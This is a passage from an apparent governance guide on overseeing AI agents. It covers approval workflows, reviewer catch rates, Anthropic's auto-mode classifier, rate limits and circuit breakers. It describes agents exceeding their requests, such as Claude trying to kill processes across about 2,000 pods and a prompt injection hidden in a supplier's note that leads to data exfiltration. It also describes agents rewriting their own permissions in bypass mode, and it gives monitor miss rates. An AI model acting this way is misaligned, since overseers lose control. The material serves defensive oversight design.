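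The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work. The May update also recommends that organisations define which changes trigger a new review. A small prompt edit might need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy might need a full one. Replacing the model can change what the agent does even if the written rules stay the same.

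The second document is joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and five partner agencies, which CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced on 1 May. The six agencies ask organisations to state in their policies who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. They recommend giving agents little access at first, expanding it gradually, and reducing it after failures. They also want systems to check an agent's authority at every request, because a permission that was valid when the agent started may not be valid an hour later. In July, ASD's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026) repeated the advice and mentioned ways to interrupt or halt agents.

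The two documents differ on how much an organisation may decide for itself. The agencies' joint guidance would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, whereas Singapore's framework lets an organisation judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The retailer could try to justify its refund agent under Singapore's framework, but could hardly do so under the joint guidance.

The joint guidance includes a disclaimer that it is general material, not legal advice. But a company can make either document's recommendations binding by writing them into a contract. The retailer's duties under privacy, payment and consumer law still apply when an agent makes the mistake. The European Union has a binding rule on human oversight for AI systems that its law classes as high-risk.

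### A table of authority for the retailer

The retailer can list who has authority over each limit on one page. The person in the "Approves" column is the policy owner for that limit.

| Change | Proposes | Approves | May suspend | Must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the refund limit | Support manager | Head of payments | Any support lead | Finance and support staff |
| Give the agent a new tool or key | System owner | Head of security | Any engineer on call | Owner of the system that the key opens |
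| Let the agent run live migrations | Lead engineer | Head of engineering, with the head of security's agreement | Any engineer on call | Support manager and database staff |
| Trust a new destination for data | Any engineer | Head of security | Any engineer on call | System owner |
| Raise the weekly budget for expected loss | System owner | Finance director | Head of security | Board |
| Replace the model or agent tool | System owner | Head of engineering | Any engineer on call | Everyone who approves a limit |

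The person who proposes a change never approves it. Each approver also needs a deputy, or people will bypass the approvals in the table whenever an approver is on holiday.

Many people may suspend a permission, but only the policy owner may restore it. If a support lead stops refunds by mistake at 3 a.m., some customers wait a few hours for their money. If the support lead could also loosen the refund limit, the retailer might lose a lot of money before anyone else was awake.

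Sometimes a limit needs a temporary exception. Suppose a bug charges 300 customers twice for the $140 mixer. The support manager asks to let the agent refund them without individual confirmation. The head of payments approves an exception for those 300 order numbers, allowing one refund of up to $140 per order and $42,000 in total. The exception expires at 6 p.m. on Friday, and the $100 limit then applies again automatically.

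Exceptions need an end time because people complain about limits that are too strict but rarely notice ones that are too loose. The retailer should record who asked for each exception, who approved it and why. Extending an exception should require a new request. If the head of payments has renewed the same exception three times, the ordinary limit is probably wrong and needs a review.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, gives its payroll agent temporary authority. According to IMDA's case study, the human resources director issues a new digital credential before each monthly run. The credential specifies which employee records the agent can use and caps the total it can transfer at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The description comes from a company that sells such technology, but the method addresses a real problem by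 preventing last month's permission from authorizing this month's payments.

### No agent edits its own permissions

The retailer's table needs one rule without exceptions: no agent may change its own permissions. The six agencies recommend something similar, but ambiguously. They tell organisations to stop agents from changing their own privileges or delegating authority without approval, but the sentence ends "without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". A reader could take this to mean that an agent may raise its own privileges if the change expires and is recorded. The retailer should forbid even that, because an agent that misunderstands its task could do plenty of damage before the change expires.

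Claude Code shows how such a rule can fail. The default block rules cover an agent that tries to edit its permission settings, but they apply only in auto mode. In bypass mode, Claude Code skips prompts even for changes to the folder that holds a project's settings. An agent in that mode could therefore rewrite some of its rules without anyone seeing a prompt, although it still couldn't override the organisation's managed settings.

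An agent may safely propose a change to its limits if a person decides whether to adopt it. Claude Code has a setup command that drafts a list of trusted systems from the project's files and the commands in recent sessions. The user has to accept or discard the whole draft and can edit individual entries only afterwards. A hurried user could easily accept a list of 30 entries in which 29 are sensible and one is a public file-sharing site. The retailer should have the security team review each entry before anyone adds it to the managed settings.

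The retailer should store its rules where the agent's key lets it read them but not change them. The agent also shouldn't be able to approve its own requests or create a second agent with broader access. If the head of payments uses an agent for her email, that agent shouldn't run under the account she uses to approve refund limits.

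## Place human approvals and test whether they work

The retailer's software sends refunds above $100 to a person for approval, and an engineer has to approve each migration before the release system runs it. The expected-loss rule relied on the assumption that this engineer catches half of the bad scripts, but nobody has measured the actual share. If it is much lower, the engineer's approval step mostly adds delay.

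### What the reviewer needs to see

People can approve requests without evaluating them. In TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an executive at the finance software company Basware describes people who get a few hundred unexplained recommendations by lunchtime and click through them. The executive wants reviewers to know why each request was escalated, and to have enough time to examine it and the freedom to refuse it.

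They also need to see the exact change and its target. Suppose a ticket asks for the removal of 41 test accounts, and the agent writes a migration that would delete 41,000 accounts. The engineer might get either of these requests:

| | Weak request | Better request |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Run migration 212 | Delete accounts marked "test" |
| Target | Database | Live customer database |
| Effect | Missing | Deletes 41,000 of 1.2 million accounts, according to a trial run on a copy |
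| Reason for escalation | Missing | Deletes live customer records |
| Way back | Missing | Restore this morning's copy, in about three hours |

The better request makes the mistake easy to spot. With the weak one, the engineer would have to open the script and work out what it does.

In Podala Narasimha's similar proposal for Kubernetes agents, the gateway holds the call and shows the reviewer who requested it, the rationale, the exact arguments and a preview of what would change. The preview should come from the software that will make the change, because the agent's own explanation may be wrong or an attacker may have influenced it. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with compromised agents, and only 8.6% noticed the deception.

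Many real prompts are closer to the weak request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents' problems with files and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, and some reports had both problems. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script.

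*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much approval decisions depend on what the reviewer sees on screen. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows what went into the file.

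The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the approval screen, 20 to each. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them malicious.

| What the screen contained | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
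| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Giving people the facts produced the biggest improvement. Organising those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, the last screen led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers with either screen approved 7 of 30. People still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests on the best screen.

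Careful review of 200 requests a day, at 33 seconds each, would take nearly two hours, so the retailer has to either schedule that time or send people fewer requests. It should also match requests to reviewers' skills, since a support lead can judge a refund but probably not a migration. If managers blame reviewers for every delay, the reviewers aren't really free to refuse requests.

### Tie each approval to one exact call

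An approval is only useful if the agent then does what the person approved. Podala Narasimha's gateway ensures this with a hash, a short code that a program computes from some data and that changes if the data changes. At the retailer, it could work like this:

1. The agent requests a $140 refund for the mixer.
2. The gateway holds the call and computes a hash from the tool's name and arguments.
3. The support lead approves the refund, and the gateway stores her approval with the hash and an expiry time 15 minutes away.
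4. Just before paying, the gateway computes the hash again. If it matches and the approval is still valid, the gateway makes the payment and marks the approval as used.

If the agent changes the order number to the one for the oven, the hash no longer matches, and the support lead gets a new request. Marking the approval as used prevents the agent from paying the same $140 more than once.

The hash has to cover everything that determines what the action does. If it covers only a migration script's name, the agent could get approval for a harmless script and then replace its contents. The gateway should include the script's contents in the hash and run exactly that version.

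The approval should expire because circumstances can change even if the call stays the same. If the support lead approves the refund on Friday and the agent sends it on Monday, a colleague may have repaid the customer over the weekend. Requests should expire too, and the gateway should refuse the action if nobody answers in time.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Someone who has approved the same command 20 times may want to allow it permanently, or may just be tired of the prompt. The paper also recommends distinguishing a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. If the support lead refuses a $1,400 refund because the amount is wrong, the agent may try again with $140, but if she refuses because the customer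 isn't owed anything, it shouldn't offer $1,400 of store credit instead.

### Decide which actions need a person

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order for these decisions. The software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and asks a person about everything else.

"Everything else" can easily fill up with decisions that nobody wanted to make in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied each action. Another group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask"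 or "never" for each.

The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When those rules later required them to review actions that went beyond the request, they approved 67%, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. The two rates aren't entirely comparable, because the rules determined which actions the rule-setters saw, but choosing "ask" clearly didn't commit people to refusing anything.

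The retailer should use "ask" where a person is likely to know something the rule can't express, such as whether a rude driver justifies a $20 apology. If reviewers always give the same answer for the same reason, the policy owner should consider replacing "ask" with "allow" or "refuse".

### Approve a plan or every step

An agent can ask a person to approve its plan once, before it starts, or to approve each action as it goes. Claude Code users seem to treat these requests very differently. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans.

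This doesn't show that people are 13 times better at finding danger in plans. A developer may reject a plan because she prefers another design, and far more plans than commands may deserve rejection. Still, a plan gives her something to evaluate, while a single command may mean little without the steps around it.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checkpoints during a task where they should minimise the total time, including the time to find a mistake, correct it and redo the later steps. In a test with 48 participants, 81% preferred these checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time on average. Participants in an earlier interview study had disliked checking only at the end, but one said that doing the task without the agent would be better than having to check every step. The experiment didn't measure whether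 people stopped dangerous actions, and it didn't compare the checkpoints with approval at every step.

Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. A web page it reads halfway through could change what it does next. The gateway therefore needs to turn the plan into limits it can enforce.

Suppose the agent proposes to move customers' postcodes into a new column of the live database, using four scripts that would copy the database, add the column, fill it, and delete the old column. An engineer could approve the plan once, and the release system could then run the first three scripts if their hashes matched those in the plan. The deletion would need its own approval after the engineer had checked the new column. Any other change the agent proposed would need a new approval.

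The research system in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) combines similar checks. Users can edit the plan, must approve irreversible actions, and get a summary to verify at the end. But a preliminary study of the system concluded that current review mechanisms are wordy and leave people and agents prone to error, so adding checks doesn't necessarily improve oversight.

### How many dangerous requests people catch

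Anthropic measured this in a study published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run that command.

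The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both people and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated reviewer alone. People added very little as a second check on these commands.

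Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say in its post whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product that did better. The testers were working on projects that weren't their own, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Engineers who would have to repair the damage themselves might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made the task easier.

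Anthropic also has some evidence from real projects. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic concedes in an earlier post on how it built auto mode that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

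The 97% approval rate is much weaker evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests if only 2% were unsafe. Nobody can tell from the approval rate alone whether the requests the reviewer refused were the unsafe ones.

Independent experiments found better performance:

| Study | Reviewers | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
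| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people without software backgrounds | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence screen | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

"Bad" means something different in each study. For example, most of Yan's participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, a call that exceeded the request but would hardly hurt anyone.

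The gap is most likely due to how often bad requests appeared. A reviewer who sees a suspicious request every minute or two stays alert, but one who has just approved 50 safe commands expects the next to be safe. Reviewing was also the participants' main job in the two independent studies, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare, and they recommend studies that vary how often violations occur. Anthropic's result may be the better guide for the retailer, where perhaps one migration in 500 is bad.

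Older research on automation supports this. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, and pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Both conditions apply to a developer who keeps getting prompts in the middle of her work.

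Wu and colleagues also surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This suggests that developers who review code carefully may not take the same care when approving actions, though the sample doesn't represent all developers and people may not describe their own habits accurately.

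### What a low catch rate means for the policy

In the retailer's production example, a migration has an expected loss of $400 without review, each review costs $20, and the retailer tolerates $50 of residual risk. The result depends heavily on q, the share of bad scripts that the reviewer catches:

| Share caught (q) | Expected loss that review prevents | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
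| 50%, the original guess | $200 | $200 |
| 13.6%, Anthropic's average | $54 | $346 |
| 5%, after 50 or more prompts | $20 | $380 |

At 13.6%, the review is still worth its $20 cost, but the remaining $346 is almost seven times the tolerance. At 5%, the review barely covers its cost.

More reviewers wouldn't solve this. Two independent reviewers who each caught 13.6% would catch about 25% between them. The retailer would need 15 such reviewers for every migration to reach the 87.5% that the tolerance requires.

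The lower figure also nearly eliminates the middle tier of the policy. Without review, a migration stays within the tolerance if its unrecoverable loss is at most $25,000. A reviewer who catches half of the bad scripts raises that limit to $50,000, but one who catches 13.6% raises it only to about $28,900. The retailer should let the agent run migrations with a possible unrecoverable loss below $25,000 and block nearly everything above that until it has better recovery or a more reliable check.

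Better recovery would reduce the expected loss to $40. A review with a 13.6% catch rate would then save about $5 but cost $20. The retailer should therefore spend its next hour of engineering time practising restores rather than adding another approval.

A support lead who compares a refund with a complaint may do much better than Anthropic's testers, who were looking at commands in a coding tool. But until the retailer has measured how many mistakes she catches, it should assume in its calculations that she catches none.

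### Test reviewers with planted requests

The retailer can measure q by adding harmless fake requests to the ordinary queue:

1. Write requests that a competent reviewer should refuse, such as an oven refund for a complaint about a mixer.
2. Add about one for every 50 real requests, at varying times of day.
3. Make the gateway discard each fake request whatever the reviewer answers.
4. Record the answer, the time it took and how many requests the reviewer had already handled that day.
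5. Tell the reviewer about the test straight afterwards.

With 200 real requests a day, the retailer would plant four test requests a day and reach 100 in 25 days. Managers should tell reviewers that tests take place but not when. Knowing this may make reviewers more alert, in which case the measured rate applies only while the tests continue.

Suppose reviewers catch 14 of the 100. The true rate could be higher or lower, and a Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a proportion, gives the plausible range:

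```
( k/n + z²/2n ± z · √( (k/n)(1 − k/n)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )
```

Here k is the number caught, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is roughly 9% to 22%. If the same rate applied to migrations, review would prevent between about $35 and $90 of the $400 expected loss. More than $300 would remain either way, so the retailer wouldn't need a more precise estimate to decide.

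A much smaller test could mislead the retailer. If reviewers caught 3 of 20, the interval would run from about 5% to 36%. Small improvements are also hard to detect. If the retailer introduced a better approval screen and the number caught rose from 14 to 20 in 100, the difference could easily be due to chance. The formula also treats every answer as independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if one tired reviewer gave 40 of the answers.

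The retailer should also count refusals of legitimate requests, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch all 100 fakes but leave customers without their refunds. Managers who punish reviewers for missing a fake will encourage them to refuse everything. The results are more useful for changing the screen, the workload or the rule than for punishing reviewers.

Migrations are too rare for this method. At two a week and one fake for every 50 real scripts, planting 100 fakes would take about 48 years. Instead, the retailer could have its engineers review a batch of old scripts, including a few altered to do damage. Because the engineers would know it was an exercise and would see bad scripts more often than usual, they would probably catch more than in ordinary work. If they still missed most of the altered scripts, the retailer would know not to rely on that approval.

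### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires their developers, which the law calls providers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the text published by the European Commission, the design must enable those people to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

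- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 separately requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

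Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. But when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

High-risk systems fall into two main groups. One covers uses listed in Annex III of the law, including certain systems for biometrics, critical infrastructure, recruitment, employee evaluation and access to education. The other covers AI in products, such as toys, that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An agent that issues refunds for kitchen equipment probably belongs to neither group. If the retailer sold in the EU and used an agent to screen job applicants there, Article 14 would probably apply to that agent.

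The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

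Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch, and a provider might try to meet the requirement on automation bias with a warning in the manual, which probably wouldn't change much. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also approve more actions, but the finding gives little reason to think that awareness alone makes people careful. Testing reviewers with planted requests would give a company much better evidence of whether they can oversee the system effectively.

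## Limit actions that happen faster than people can review

The retailer's engineers can easily review two migrations a week, but a company with 1,000 agents can't review everything this way. If each agent raises 40 requests a day and each request takes a minute to review, the reviews take 40,000 minutes a day. A reviewer who works seven hours a day has 420 minutes, so the company needs about 95 full-time reviewers. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that enterprises will soon deploy agents by the thousands.

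The estimate of 95 reviewers is optimistic because it assumes that requests arrive evenly during the shift and that nobody takes a break. If agents worked around the clock, about 70% of their requests would arrive outside any one seven-hour shift. Even if each review took only 33 seconds, the median time on the best approval screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the company would still need 52 reviewers.

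Kaptein and colleagues argue that a policy should determine when to ask a person and what to show them. They also point out that an agent may break a rule before it reaches the approval gate. If the policy sent only 1% of the 40,000 requests to people, one reviewer could just about handle those 400. Software would have to decide the other 39,600, so the company needs to know how much harm an agent could do before anyone stopped it.

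### How much damage happens before the stop

A simple formula gives a rough answer:

```
damage = action rate × (detection time + response time) × loss per action
```

Detection time runs from the first wrong action until somebody notices. Response time runs from then until the agent's last action. Suppose the retailer's agent starts deleting the wrong customer records. An alert reaches an engineer after 60 seconds, and she needs another 240 seconds to log in and cancel the agent's key. At ten records a second, the agent deletes 3,000 records in those 300 seconds.

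The retailer can also start from the loss it is willing to accept. If it can afford to lose at most 100 records in 300 seconds, the agent may delete one record every three seconds. The permitted speed depends heavily on how soon somebody can stop the agent:

| How the agent is stopped | Total time | Fastest rate for a loss of 100 records |
|---|---|---|
| Software cuts off its key | 10 seconds | Ten records a second |
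| An engineer is at her desk | 300 seconds | One every 3 seconds |
| An engineer is asleep | 1 hour | One every 36 seconds |
| Staff read a report the next morning | 10 hours | One every 6 minutes |

The retailer should base its limit on the slowest response it expects, or set a lower limit at night. An organisation that relies on quarterly audits could take three months to detect a problem. TechTarget's *Building governance for machine speed* makes this argument for continuous monitoring, though its author works for an analyst firm with business ties to technology vendors.

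The formula only works if somebody has also limited the loss per action. PocketOS lost its database and recent backups in a single call, so no limit on calls per minute would have prevented the loss. Anthropic describes a similar internal case in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs). Claude had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran, but a limit of one command every three seconds would have let the first one through. The retailer should count the records or machines that each call affects and refuse any call that affects too many.

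Several agents can also exceed a limit together even when each obeys it. Ten agents that each delete one record every three seconds could delete 1,000 records in 300 seconds. The retailer should enforce the limit at the database or the gateway, where it can count all the agents' actions together. The violation budget that Kaptein and colleagues propose covers all of an organisation's agents together. With a budget of 0.1, the expected number of tasks under way that end in a violation can be at most 0.1. Ten tasks that each have a 2% chance of ending in a violation would exceed the budget, with an expected total of 0.2, even if each task looked safe by itself.

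### Five kinds of brake

The retailer could combine five mechanisms that don't depend on a person reacting in time. One is a circuit breaker, which automatically stops an agent when a set condition is met.

| Mechanism | Example at the retailer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | One refund every 30 seconds | One very large action, or a slow series of wrong ones |
| Spending or action budget | $2,000 of refunds a day | Harm within the budget, or harm that the budget doesn't count |
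| Staged rollout | New prices on 1% of products for an hour | Faults that appear only later or at full volume |
| Automatic rollback | Restore the old settings if orders fall by half | Shipped goods, sent emails and faults in the old version |
| Circuit breaker | Cancel the refund key after two refunds of one order | Harm that doesn't meet the condition |

The rate limit comes from the formula. If each refund is at most $100 and the retailer can tolerate losing $1,000 in 300 seconds, it can allow ten refunds in that time, or one every 30 seconds. A backlog of 300 refunds would then take two and a half hours, which few customers would notice. But an agent that made one wrong $90 refund an hour would never reach the rate limit, and it would lose $2,160 in a day if the daily budget didn't stop it shortly before the day ended.

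A budget can also limit the number of steps an agent takes. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a rule whose risk score rises with each step and reaches 1 at a fixed maximum number of steps. This would stop an agent stuck in an endless loop, but the score doesn't reflect how much harm each step does, so the retailer still needs its weekly budget for expected loss.

A circuit breaker should cancel the agent's key or block its calls at the gateway, not just tell the agent to stop. The retailer also has to choose a trigger that ordinary work rarely sets off. Software that checks for trouble every five minutes makes 288 checks a day, so a false alarm rate of 1% would stop the agent about three times a day, and staff would soon switch the breaker off.

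Stopping an agent during a migration may leave the database half converted. The retailer should run migrations so that the database either completes the whole change or undoes it. A person should decide when the agent starts again, because if the breaker reset itself, the agent could repeat the damage after every reset.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock traders faced this problem before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, an automated system at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of mistaken orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Most of the detail comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings. It paid a $12 million penalty, according to an SEC press release (2013).

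Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop this function once the customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 the firm installed new software that reused the old function's on-switch, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers.

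When 212 customer orders reached that server, the old function kept buying and selling long after it had filled them. It made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes, an average of about 1,480 trades a second at a loss of roughly $115 each. At that average rate, stopping it after ten seconds would have limited the loss to about $1.7 million, though the real figure would depend on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares.

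Knight had several brakes, but none of them stopped the orders:

| Brake | What Knight had | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | It installed the software over several days | Nobody checked for a missed server, and the trading programme that used the switch began only on 1 August |
| Warnings | A system sent staff 97 emails before the market opened | Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them |
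| Position limit | $2 million for the account that collected the unexplained trades | No software enforced it |
| Monitoring | Senior staff watched the positions grow | The screen lagged, didn't show the limits and couldn't stop orders |
| Rollback | Staff removed the new software from the seven correct servers | The old function then started on those servers too |

Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If those positions had grown at a steady rate in that one account, they would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. Connecting the existing limit to the router could have prevented almost all of the loss.

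Knight also had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect the router. They looked for the cause while it kept trading. The retailer should give its on-call engineers written permission to cut off the agent before diagnosing the problem, because arguing about it would delay the response.

### Pre-trade limits as a model for agents

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in 2010. It covers brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls designed to reject orders that:

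- would push a customer or the broker over a preset total for credit or capital
- fall outside price or size limits, singly or over a short period
- appear to be duplicates

The broker must keep these financial controls under its direct and exclusive control. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that, under the rule, a person may do the checking only if the whole trade is manual, as when a floor broker takes an order by telephone and writes it on a paper ticket. If any electronic system helps carry out the trade, the broker needs automated checks before the trade. The broker should also be prepared to show why it chose each threshold, and it can't simply accept a vendor's word that a tool works.

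The retailer can copy much of this for refunds by capping each refund, capping the total and checking for duplicates. The head of payments should be able to explain why the limit is $100. But the rule already applied to Knight when its router failed, so a legal duty doesn't guarantee that a company has working controls.

The comparison with stock trading holds for fast, repeated actions with a clear price, but it's weaker for the rest of an agent's work. A stock order includes its size and usually a price limit, while a migration script may not show how many records it will delete. A dollar limit can cover both leaked addresses and deleted tables only if someone assigns a dollar value to each. An agent might also respond to a rejection by searching for a forgotten password, which a trading router wouldn't do. Finally, Knight could sell its unwanted shares at a loss, but a company can't undo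 a leak of customer data.

Markets also have safeguards outside any one firm. SEC staff mention circuit breakers for individual stocks and rules on clearly erroneous trades. There is no exchange between the retailer's agent and its database, so the retailer has to build its own safeguards.

The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, keeps a chapter on the market access rule and adds a section on generative AI. In that section, FINRA says autonomous agents may require new kinds of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). This suggests that FINRA doesn't consider the existing trading controls sufficient for agents.

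### An automated reviewer for actions without a price

Fixed limits apply whether or not the user wanted a particular file deleted, but an automated reviewer, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, can at least compare the deletion with the user's request.

Claude Code lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without a classifier check. The classifier judges most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

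The check has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the second stage looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. The second stage can therefore release actions but never add new blocks, which reduces false alarms and increases misses:

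| What Anthropic tested | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by its employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the request | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If the same rates applied to 40,000 harmless requests a day, the first stage alone would block 3,400 of them, and the two stages together would block 160. A company could instead send everything the first stage flagged to people. That would take about eight reviewers rather than 95, but they would spend nearly all their time on false alarms and could easily miss the few dangerous requests.

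The 17% figure is about nine of 52 actions, with a Wilson interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused them or somebody had flagged them later, so the sample omits mistakes that nobody noticed.

For the retailer's production migration, with an expected loss of $400, a 17% miss rate leaves $68 of residual risk, which is above the $50 tolerance. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, the classifier missed only 11% of the commands, which would leave $44, within the tolerance. The retailer can't tell which rate is closer to the one for its own migrations, so it shouldn't let the classifier approve them alone.

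In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The agent should therefore be unable to take some actions, even when the user appears to have approved them. For example, the retailer bans the agent from running live migrations.

When the classifier refuses an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. A false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks a person. If the agent is running without a user interface, the process ends instead. This circuit breaker counts refusals, so it doesn't protect against a harmful action that the classifier allows.

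Anthropic reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a refusal, and it takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But the figure doesn't show how many of the refusals were correct. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

### What the flagged sessions show

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions looks more favourable to auto mode. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Auto mode did better at every severity level Anthropic tested. The sessions date from May and June 2026 and come from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

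The percentages are hard to interpret because they leave out every session that Anthropic's systems didn't flag. Suppose auto mode and manual approval each had 30,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 300 in auto mode and 100 with manual approval. The same percentages would then mean about seven harmful sessions in auto mode and six with manual approval. Anthropic doesn't give the numbers needed to rule this out.

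Users also chose their own mode, and the model that graded the harm may have made some of the same mistakes as the classifier. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode isn't more dangerous than ordinary clicking, but it can't show that auto mode cuts harm by more than half.

### Whether advance limits are enough

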